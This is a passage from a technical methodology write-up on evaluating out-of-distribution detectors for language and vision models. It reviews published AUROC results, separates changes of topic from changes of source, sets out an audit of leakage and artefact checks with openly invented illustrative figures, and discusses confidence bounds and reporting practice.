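The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels when the classifier compares labels, but it remains in the likelihood of the whole text, $p(x)=p(\phi_s(x))\,p(\phi_b(x))$.

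The table shows AUROCs for some of the pairs. The last column is for a bag-of-words classifier trained on labelled texts from both sides of each pair.

| ID data | OOD data | What changes | Likelihood | Softmax | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost, 5 classes | HuffPost, 36 other classes | Classes | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, 10 other classes | Classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
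| IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Source and subject | 0.779 | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| Yelp business reviews | IMDB film reviews | Source and subject | 0.866 | 0.618 | 1.000 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | Source and subject | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |

Softmax did better than likelihood on both pairs with new classes, but likelihood did better on 11 of the 12 pairs in which the labels stayed the same and the background changed. A classifier trained on word counts separated all 12 of those pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.967, so telling them apart doesn't require a language model if labelled examples are available. On HuffPost, the word-count classifier did worse than softmax, so its score isn't an upper limit on what a detector could achieve.

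"Background" here is broader than "source". A Yelp restaurant review differs from an IMDB film review in both subject and website. The change counts as a background shift only because the labels are still positive and negative. A high likelihood score on this pair could come from recognising either the new subject or the new website.

Arora and colleagues avoided this with a more controlled experiment. They appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia for the ID examples and online comments for the OOD examples. Likelihood detected the OOD examples better as the appended text got longer, while softmax responded much less. They then moved HuffPost classes from the ID group to the OOD group, ten at a time, and softmax was more sensitive to this change than likelihood.

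These AUROCs are now mainly of historical interest because both models have fewer than 120 million parameters. Even in 2021, replacing RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large closed the gap with the likelihood method on IMDB and Yelp, perhaps because the larger model represents more of the background. The change made little difference on the HuffPost classes.

### When repetition looks normal

Likelihood did far worse than chance on some sets of texts designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The in-distribution data was MNLI, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis.

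| OOD examples | Likelihood | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from fixed templates, with high word overlap (HANS) | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| "and true is true" added to the premise five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| Questions of numerical reasoning | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| Hypothesis repeats the premise with a word replaced by its opposite | 0.045 | 0.553 |

In the last row, GPT-2 processes the hypothesis right after a nearly identical premise, so almost every word of the hypothesis is easy to predict. This repetition raises the likelihood and makes the altered examples look more normal than real ones. Reversing the score's sign would give an AUROC of 0.955, but the score would be measuring repetition rather than new content or a new source. Arora and colleagues point out that someone could exploit repetition to get unwanted text past a likelihood-based detector.

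They also used the original IMDB film reviews as ID and versions that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment as OOD. Likelihood scored 0.535 and softmax 0.637. A detector arguably shouldn't flag the edited reviews at all, because they are still film reviews with valid labels.

Frozen RoBERTa's distance scores don't use next-word probabilities, so they may not share this weakness. But they would be worth testing in the same way, with an irrelevant change that makes OOD texts easier to predict or more uniform.

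### New objects from the same image collection

New content is easier to separate from a new source with images, because researchers can draw both ID and OOD examples from one collection. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as ID data and took new objects from ImageNet-21K, a larger set collected in the same way. They removed any class that contained an ID class or belonged to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ID class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap in untidy ways, and pairs that people confuse, such as violas and violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

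They applied nine detection scores to 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROCs for three of the scores. OpenImage-O also contains new objects, but comes from a different collection.

| Score | OpenImage-O as OOD | ImageNet-OOD as OOD | Sketches of known objects as ID, ImageNet-OOD as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.307 |
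| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.263 |

Both distance scores performed much worse when the new objects came from the same collection as the old ones. In the last column, a detector that used only content would score a sketch of a known object above a photograph of an unknown one. Nearest neighbour scored the photograph higher in about 74% of pairs.

These comparisons don't measure how large each change is, and a sketch may be farther from a photograph than one object is from another. Yang and colleagues therefore used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its closest ID image. They compared new objects with altered versions of known objects (ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and other renderings) at similar distances. Three of the newer scores still detected the renderings more easily than the new objects.

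In one example, a detector called ViM ranked a photograph of an ostrich as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. It ranked a zoomed-in version as more normal than only 61.6% of them, even though the classifier was 98% confident of the right answer for that version.

Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. The detectors scored blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, while the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD stayed near 0.5. They consider any departure from 0.5 a failure, because an untrained network has no in-distribution data. That argument is weaker for a detector with a fit set, because the fit set defines what is normal regardless of the network's weights. But the result shows that some changes of style can be detected without any learning, while new objects from the same collection were not detected.

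### Grading each kind of change

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a partly different conclusion in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that there is no sharp boundary at which an image becomes OOD, so they graded images by how much their content and style differed from ImageNet-1K.

Long and colleagues graded the test images using CLIP, which represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. They wrote captions that varied either the object or the style, and trained a rotation of the space that put content in one half of each vector and style in the other. They measured each test image's distance from the ID images in both halves and divided each distance into eight levels, which gave 64 groups. They applied this method to ImageNet-21K photographs and to generated images in 51 styles, then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained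 on ImageNet-1K.

The table shows how many percentage points the AUROC changes, on average, with each extra level.

| Score | Real images, content | Real images, style | Generated images, content | Generated images, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |

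On real images, content affected detection most, and a larger change of style made new objects slightly harder to detect. On generated images, a larger change of style made new objects easier to detect, and style affected the Mahalanobis detector about as much as content did.

Long and colleagues suggest that styles vary little within ImageNet-21K. On their account, a modest change of style only obscures the object, whereas a drastic one, such as a paper cut-out, looks unfamiliar in itself. This would reconcile their results with those of Yang and colleagues, whose sketches and renderings are also drastic changes of style.

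However, one level of content and one level of style aren't equal steps, so the columns can't show which matters more in general. The levels also depend on how well CLIP separates content from style. New content and new style were also correlated in the real images, and the group with the most new content and the least new style had only 898 of the 11.6 million images.

Both studies tested classifiers trained on the ID images, so their numbers don't transfer to a frozen language model. But the studies show that a detector can appear worse at finding new content when the ID and OOD data come from the same collection.

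### Should a detector respond to a new source?

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, object to cross-dataset tests on principle. Every dataset has quirks from the way people collected it, and a detector can score well by recognising them. They argue that a useful image classifier should cope with a new camera or a different compression method, and that a detector should flag only a change in what matters for the task.

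To show how easy some benchmarks were, they built a detector that modelled only the colour values of individual pixels. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its average precision (which summarises precision across all thresholds) was between 0.968 and 0.998 on four of the five standard OOD datasets. They then held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn and treated it as OOD. The pixel detector averaged 0.112, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance, while a classifier's maximum softmax probability averaged 0.349.

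Ahmed and Courville recommend such held-out classes as the default test because the collection process stays the same. But they note that people often photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector could rely on the hand or the track instead of the object. News sections may contain similar cues, such as scores in sports reports and ingredient lists in food articles.

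Still, someone running a filter may want to know about any change of source. Arora and colleagues argue this for settings such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction can be harmful and nobody knows in advance which kind of change will occur. A hospital might reasonably want a person to check notes from a clinic that is new to the system, even if they describe familiar illnesses.

Which position is right depends on how accurate the classifier remains on the new source, which Arora and colleagues also measured. A sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp, so rejecting Yelp reviews would have been pointless. A natural language inference classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 67.5% on RTE, where flagging the inputs would have been useful. A detector that responds only to the source would flag both Yelp and RTE. This is a reason to report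 the classifier's accuracy on the OOD texts alongside AUROC whenever the labels still apply.

### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that better benchmarks wouldn't fix the problem. Someone using a detector wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Both scores often identify inputs from a different distribution, but nothing guarantees that they will.

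They identify two sources of error in distance scores. First, the features may not contain the difference between in-distribution and OOD inputs. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, and its Mahalanobis AUROC on dogs was only 0.537. Second, the features may contain the difference, but irrelevant directions may obscure it when the distance is computed. Using the OOD data to choose the most useful principal components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the components that helped with one OOD dataset hurt detection of others, so an experimenter can't choose them without knowing which OOD inputs will appear.

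Larger models reduced both errors but did not eliminate them. A linear supervised probe on features from DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data, still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD. A linear classifier can miss a curved boundary that a nearest-neighbour score would detect, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

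They make a similar argument about likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

A model of the ID data supplies only $p(x\mid\text{ID})$, but the odds that $x$ is OOD also depend on the unknown $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$. In one example, ID values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring with the true ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because −2 and 2 get the same score. A badly wrong model centred far below zero ranks smaller values as more normal and reaches about 0.92. It does better only because the OOD values happen to be larger, on average, than the ID values.

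Their one experiment with text used the language model BART, fine-tuned on MNLI. With uncertainty scores, the FPR95 was above 0.95 on SNLI and above 0.92 on QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with possible answers. The reply to the Yelp result also applies to SNLI. It uses the same three labels as MNLI, so whether accepting its examples is an error depends on what the detector is for. QNLI is a different task, so accepting its examples is harder to defend.

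Part of this criticism may apply less to a frozen language model. It is aimed mainly at classifiers that learn only what separates the ID classes, whereas RoBERTa learned from a huge range of text and may represent distinctions that no ID label requires. Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pre-training as a useful measure. But the argument about irrelevant directions still applies in full to a frozen model.

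In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) agree that training limits what a classifier can detect, but argue that detection is a sensible task within those limits. In their simplest case, a linear classifier responds only to the directions along which the means of the ID classes differ. A new class that differs only along other directions does not show up in the classifier's output, however far away it lies.

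They tested this idea on DomainNet, which labels each image by object and by domain, such as painting or clip art. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify images by object and another to classify the same images by domain. They then tested each model on unfamiliar objects in known domains, and on known objects in an unfamiliar domain. The AUROCs below are from the version of the experiment with clip art as the unfamiliar domain.

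| Network trained to sort | Score | New objects, known domains | Known objects, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Maximum softmax probability | 0.731 | 0.530 |
| Objects | Nearest neighbour | 0.645 | 0.737 |
| Domains | Maximum softmax probability | 0.510 | 0.845 |
| Domains | Nearest neighbour | 0.507 | 0.839 |

The network trained on domains could barely detect new objects. The one trained on objects could detect both kinds of change, but the nearest-neighbour method detected the new domain more easily than the new objects. The theory describes the classifier's output, but the classifier's features evidently retain information about domain that isn't needed to predict the object labels.

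The size of the change also mattered. When the new domain was quick line drawings instead of clip art, the object network's softmax AUROC rose to 0.804, while its accuracy at naming the objects was only 14.5%, compared with 61.7% on clip art. Detection was easier on the domain where the classifier failed, which is what someone running a filter would want.

Learning to predict missing words rewards a language model for representing both the subject of a text and its source. We can't infer from this theory which of the two will dominate the model's distance scores, so we have to measure it.

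### A two-by-two test for text

The test compares one ID group with three OOD groups, one with a new topic, one with a new source and one with both. Customer reviews are a convenient example because people review books and films on several websites.

| | Books | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Fit set and ID test texts | New topic, same source |
| Another site | Goodreads: same topic, new source | IMDB: both new |

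The detector computes its statistics from Amazon book reviews and scores new texts from all four groups. This gives three AUROCs, each comparing the same ID test texts with one of the other groups.

Reviews of one book share its title and characters, so the test should use books that don't appear in the fit set. Otherwise, the ID texts would look normal just because they mention familiar names. To keep the topic the same down to the individual title, the Goodreads reviews should cover the same test books as the Amazon ones, and the IMDB reviews should cover the same films as Amazon's. All four groups should match in length, date and the balance of positive and negative opinions. Some people post the same review on two sites, so the test should exclude near copies.

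The made-up AUROCs below illustrate the main patterns.

| New topic only | New source only | Both new | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 | The detector responds to the source and hardly notices the topic |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 1.00 | The detector responds to the topic and ignores the source |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Either change is enough |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.998 | Two moderate effects combine into a near-perfect score |
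| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | The detector hardly responds to either change |

The usual cross-dataset test reports only the third column, where the first four rows look almost the same. That can be misleading, as the fourth row shows. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a new topic or a new source each lowers the average score by 2. Either change alone gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the effects add up, both together lower the average by 4 and give an AUROC of 0.998.

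Frozen RoBERTa's published results look most like the first row, since it separated two sets of film reviews better than it detected new subjects within HuffPost. But the ID datasets differed, and the film reviews also differed in length and format, so these results can't replace a test in which the four groups match. Hofmann and colleagues improved detection of news from other publishers, but this result also covers only part of the table, because the improvement may come from greater sensitivity to the source, with no gain on new topics.

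If the AUROC for new topics is low, a supervised probe on Amazon's book and film reviews can show whether the vectors encode the difference between the two topics. If the probe succeeds, it is useful to fit the detector on book reviews from both Amazon and Goodreads, so that the website varies among the ID texts. Book reviews from a third site should then look more normal, while film reviews should still look unusual. If both groups look normal, adding the Goodreads reviews has only made the detector less sensitive.

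With two newspapers that each have politics and sport sections, the experimenter could run a fuller version of the test, using each of the four combinations of paper and section as the fit set in turn. Averaging the four results would reduce the influence of any one unusual group. The experimenter would have to remove news agency stories that both papers carry.

As with the graded images, a change of topic and a change of source can't be measured on the same scale. Books and films may be closer together than Amazon and Goodreads, or further apart. The test should therefore include small and large changes of each kind. For topic, it could compare crime novels with romances, books with films, and books with kitchen equipment, using only Amazon reviews. If a detector fitted on Amazon book reviews scores even kitchen equipment reviews as normal but flags book reviews from Goodreads, it is very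 hard to maintain that it recognises new content.

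## In what order should the checks be run, and how is each result read?

The checks can share most of their computation. Testing 20 Newsgroups against RTE takes 19,846 texts: 11,314 posts in the fit set, 5,532 test posts and 3,000 RTE examples. Their RoBERTa-base vectors fill only about 61 MB, so the experimenter can compute them once and reuse them. The checks that need the least computation also catch coding errors, which would spoil every later result.

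Before running the checks, the experimenter should reproduce the published score and write down what will count as a pass. Balachandran set both limits of the contamination test before the controlled experiment and used an automated test to confirm that no statistic was fitted on OOD data.

1. **Null test on random halves.** This reuses the saved vectors. If the AUROC isn't close to 0.5, nothing else is worth running until the code is fixed.
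2. **Duplicate search.** The experimenter looks for near copies of test posts in the fit set, drops the affected test posts and recomputes the score.
3. **Blind baselines.** These need no language model. Baselines trained on labels can have leaks of their own, though. When Das and colleagues kept each author's books on one side of the split in BookMIA, the AUROC of their word-count classifier fell from 0.914 to 0.803. With newsgroups, whole discussions should stay on one side.
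4. **Length and format matching.** Comparing only texts of similar length reuses the saved scores. Cutting or cleaning the texts requires new vectors.
5. **Random-weight encoder.** Each random draw requires a full set of new vectors, for both the original and the matched texts.
6. **Same-source class split.** Holding out one newsgroup at a time costs little, because the vectors already exist. It comes this late because a low score is hard to interpret without the earlier results.
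7. **Post-cutoff text.** The computing is cheap, but collecting and matching new texts is slow. A search of the public training corpora fits here too.
8. **Refitting or retraining without a suspect class.** Refitting takes little time, so it should follow immediately if the class split gives a suspiciously low score. Retraining is far more expensive, since, as Balachandran points out, checking $k$ suspect classes takes $k$ training runs.

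### Expected results under each explanation

The table shows what should happen to an AUROC of 1.000 if a single explanation accounts for all of it. "Holds" means the AUROC stays near 1. The last two columns split real ability into recognising a kind of text, such as news, and recognising new content within one source.

| Check | Evaluation leak | Pre-training overlap | Surface artefact | Recognises the kind of text | Recognises new content |
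|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves | Holds if test texts are in the fit set | Falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0.5 |
| Near copies removed | Falls if copies caused it | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Blind baseline instead of the model* | Holds if it uses the same leaked fit set | Falls | Holds | Holds or falls | Holds or falls |
| Length and format matched | Holds | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds |
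| Random-weight encoder* | Holds | Falls | Holds | Falls | Falls |
| Same-source class split* | Holds if test texts are in the fit set; can invert if the held-out class is | Falls | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Post-cutoff text | Holds | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Refit without the held-out class | Recovers from a low or inverted score | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The checks with an asterisk can give a clear result and still leave two or more explanations standing. Each needs a second check.

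| Check | What it cannot separate | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline with a high score | A surface artefact and real ability, because word counts also reflect subject matter | Length and format matching, where only the artefact should make the score fall |
| Random-weight encoder with a low score | Pre-training overlap and real ability, because both come from pre-training | Post-cutoff text, where only overlap should make the score fall |
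| Same-source class split with a low score | Overlap, an artefact and recognition of the kind of text | Matching to test for the artefact, then post-cutoff text to test for overlap |

Distinguishing a new topic from a new source requires the two-by-two test with reviews of books and films from different websites, because none of these pairs separates the two when both change together.

### An illustrative audit of 20 Newsgroups against RTE

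**Every result in this audit is invented**, but the dataset sizes are real. The detector is nearest neighbour with $k=1$ on frozen RoBERTa-base, and the experimenter finds the following AUROCs.

| Test | Illustrative AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original test, rerun | 0.9997 |
| Random halves of 20 Newsgroups, average of 20 splits | 0.502 |
| Near copies removed | 0.9996 |
| Length alone | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbour on word counts | 0.985 |
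| RoBERTa, format removed | 0.998 |
| RoBERTa, format removed, all texts cut to 40 tokens | 0.94 |
| Nearest neighbour on word counts, same 40-token texts | 0.86 |
| Random-weight encoder, same 40-token texts, average of five draws | 0.83 |
| Each newsgroup held out in turn, average | 0.59 |
| 40-token news passages from before July 2019 | 0.942 |
| 40-token news passages from after July 2019 | 0.935 |

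The rerun gives a score of 0.9997, which rounds to the published 1.000. The null test shows no problem, and its AUROC rises to 0.75, as expected, when the experimenter plants fit-set texts among half of the scored posts. The duplicate search turns up 212 test posts that share long passages with the fit set, mostly quotations in replies. Removing them barely changes the score, so neither kind of leak explains the result.

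On the original texts, a blind baseline that uses only length orders 93% of pairs correctly, and one that uses word counts orders 98.5%, so a language model can add little.

Removing headers, signatures, quoted lines and RTE's separator tokens lowers the AUROC only to 0.998. Also matching every text at 40 tokens lowers it to 0.94. Length evidently contributed to the original score, but something other than length or the removed markers still separates the datasets.

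If the scores in both groups are normal with equal spread, a drop in AUROC from 0.9997 to 0.94 means the detector has lost more than half of its separation between the groups. Their averages were about 4.9 standard deviations apart and are now about 2.2 apart. The detector retains 0.44 of its original 0.50 above chance, or 88%, but this figure understates the loss because AUROC changes slowly near 1.

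The fall in AUROC to 0.94 could also come from having less text. To check, the experimenter cuts every cleaned text to a quarter of its length, which keeps the posts several times longer than the RTE examples. The AUROC is then 0.99, even though most of the RTE examples are now shorter than 40 tokens. Most of the fall therefore comes from losing the length difference, and little of it from losing information.

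The blind baselines are also more useful on the 40-token texts, where length can no longer help. Word counts reach only 0.86 and the random-weight encoder 0.83, which means they put 14% and 17% of pairs in the wrong order. RoBERTa puts 6% in the wrong order, so pre-training adds something that neither length nor this comparison of word counts can supply.

The class split first gives an average of exactly 0.50, which is suspicious because that is the average to expect when the held-out groups are still in the fit set. The experimenter finds that the code removed them from the test posts but not from the fit set. Refitting without them raises the average to 0.59. Frozen RoBERTa can therefore detect new topics slightly better than chance, but not nearly well enough to explain 0.94.

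The last check is for pre-training overlap. RTE's passages come from news and Wikipedia, so the experimenter collects 400 news passages published after July 2019 and 400 older ones matched for topic, leaving out RTE's added statements. The AUROC is 0.935 on the new passages and 0.942 on the old ones, a gap that could easily be chance at this sample size. Memorised OOD passages are therefore an unlikely explanation. The newsgroup posts have no modern equivalent, so the experimenter searches OpenWebText and finds copies of 300 test posts. Those 300 score about the same as the others. RoBERTa might still have seen more of the posts in CC-News or Stories, which the search didn't cover.

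The write-up could then claim that frozen RoBERTa distinguishes newsgroup posts from news and encyclopedia passages better than simple baselines do, even when the texts don't differ in length. The original score of 1.000 overstated this ability, and the class split gives little reason to expect the detector to flag a new topic within the newsgroups. It remains partly open whether exposure to the newsgroup posts contributes to the result.

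If RoBERTa's score had fallen to 0.86 after matching, the same as word counts, the audit would have found no benefit on these texts from pre-training. If it had stayed at 0.998, the detector would not have needed length, even though length alone was enough to separate the datasets.

### How certain is a perfect score?

The published RTE result is not quite perfect. An AUROC of 0.9995 would also round to 1.000, even though about 8,300 of the 16.6 million pairs would be in the wrong order. Uppaal and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.999 for the OOD class with both scores. Perfect separation would make this area exactly 1, so at least one newsgroup post must have been ranked as more OOD than some RTE example.

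It may have taken only a few posts. If a single post looked more OOD than all 3,000 RTE examples, this area would drop to about 0.997, but the AUROC would still be 0.9998. The nearest-neighbour AUROC on RTE was 0.999 with averaged token vectors instead of the first token's vector, so at least 8,300 pairs were in the wrong order.

The usual methods for calculating a confidence interval break down when every pair really is in the right order. *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* gives a formula for the variance of an AUROC. With $n$ ID texts, $m$ OOD texts and an AUROC of $A$, it is

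$$\sigma^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n-1)(P_1-A^2)+(m-1)(P_2-A^2)}{nm}$$

where $P_1$ is the probability that two random ID texts both score higher than a random OOD text, and $P_2$ is the probability that a random ID text scores higher than two random OOD texts. If the observed separation is perfect, $A$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are all estimated as 1 and the variance comes out as zero. The bootstrap, which recalculates the AUROC on random resamples of the texts, fails too, because every resample gives 1.

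*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, a study of a blood test for sepsis, had this problem with 700 pairs formed from 53 subjects. Treating the pairs as independent gave an interval from 0.995 to 1.000, which the study rejects as far too narrow because the same subjects appear in many pairs. It instead used the 25 pairs it could form without reusing a subject. If all 25 are in the right order, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the AUROC is $0.05^{1/25}\approx0.887$.

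For RTE, the same method could use 3,000 separate pairs and would give a lower bound of about 0.999 if every pair were in the right order and the texts were independent. The precision-recall result rules out perfect order, so an ordinary bootstrap on the raw scores would be better. It should resample whole discussions instead of single posts, because replies repeat each other's text.

If a detector's true rate of accepting OOD texts at a fixed threshold is $p$, the chance that it accepts none of $n$ independent OOD texts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of $p\approx3/n$, the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 3,000 RTE examples with no errors, the bound is 0.1%.

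But the printed FPR95 of 0.000 could still include one error, because one accepted example would give a rate of only 0.00033. The upper bound would then be about 0.16%. If several RTE examples share a passage, there are fewer than 3,000 independent texts and the bound rises again. With 1,000 independent texts and no errors, the bound would be 0.3%.

This bound applies only to texts like the RTE examples. Rejecting more of them would not show how often the detector would accept legal contracts or posts from another forum. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials: seeing no harm does not show that a drug is harmless, and the result depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked.

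Testing on seven OOD datasets helps, but the seven tests are not independent, because they all use the same newsgroup posts and therefore the same threshold. The OOD datasets are also not a random sample of what a detector might encounter. Even if the tests were independent and the datasets randomly sampled, passing all seven would give a 95% lower bound of only $0.05^{1/7}\approx65\%$ on the share of datasets the detector would pass.

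### When OOD inputs are rare

As with the IMDB reviews, the 5% of ID inputs that the usual threshold rejects can far outnumber the OOD inputs it catches. The table shows how this depends on the share of OOD inputs, assuming 100,000 inputs and a detector that catches every OOD input.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
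| 10% | 10,000 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

If one input in a thousand is OOD, a person reviewing the flags would go through about 50 ordinary inputs for every OOD one, even though FPR95 is zero. AUROC wouldn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. Accuracy would be even worse, since a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

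A near-perfect detector can use a more permissive threshold. If it flagged only 0.1% of ID inputs and still caught every OOD input, the third row would have about 100 false alarms and half of the flags would be correct. Whether it can do this depends on the lowest-scoring ID texts, whose exact scores don't affect the 95% threshold. These texts are also the hardest part of the distribution to measure, because 0.1% of 5,532 test posts is only five or six posts. The experimenter would need many more to set the threshold reliably.

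### What to report

Leakage is common enough in other fields to justify asking for explicit evidence against it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They consider this a lower bound because most of the reviews checked only the text of the papers, not the code.

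They also examined 12 papers on predicting civil war whose code and data were available. Four claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, and all four had leaks. Correcting the leaks eliminated the advantage in three and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. In one paper with only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, an AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

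Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form that asks researchers to defend three claims. The first is that training and test data stay separate throughout. For an OOD detector, researchers must state exactly which ID texts they used to fit the detector and which ones it scored. Uppaal and colleagues leave this unclear. The second claim is that every input feature is legitimate, which would cover separator tokens and prompts that name the OOD classes.

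The third claim is that the test data comes from the distribution the conclusion is about. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of an autism study that left out borderline cases, which made diagnosis look easier than it is. Similarly, if the conclusion is about OOD inputs in general, a benchmark made only of unrelated datasets makes detection look easier than it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers on a completed form without the code and data, and that wrong answers might reassure reviewers. In *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) offer a broader, 32-item checklist that also covers code, uncertainty estimates and the settings in which authors don't expect their findings to hold. They designed it for scientific claims based on machine learning, not for papers that propose new methods, but say that parts of it can still be useful for such papers.

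When detection is near perfect, counts are more informative than scores rounded to three decimal places. A report on the illustrative audit could include the number of examples the detector accepted, which was 5,256 of 5,532 newsgroup posts and 1 of 3,000 RTE examples, with an upper bound of 0.16% on the RTE error rate. It should also give the number of ID posts flagged at stricter and looser thresholds, and the AUROC to enough digits to show whether any pairs were ranked in the wrong order.

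Histograms of the ID and OOD scores would show how wide the gap is between the two groups. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of exactly 1 even if one has a wide gap and the other has almost none, and a small change in the ID texts could make the second one fail. The lowest-scoring ID texts and highest-scoring OOD texts are worth reading individually, since they may be empty posts, mislabelled examples or the first signs of a real weakness.

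The experimenter should report results for each OOD dataset separately, because an average over seven can hide a failure on one. They should also hold out at least some of those datasets while choosing the layer, $k$ and the type of score. Once all the settings are fixed, they should run the detector once on the held-out datasets and report every result.
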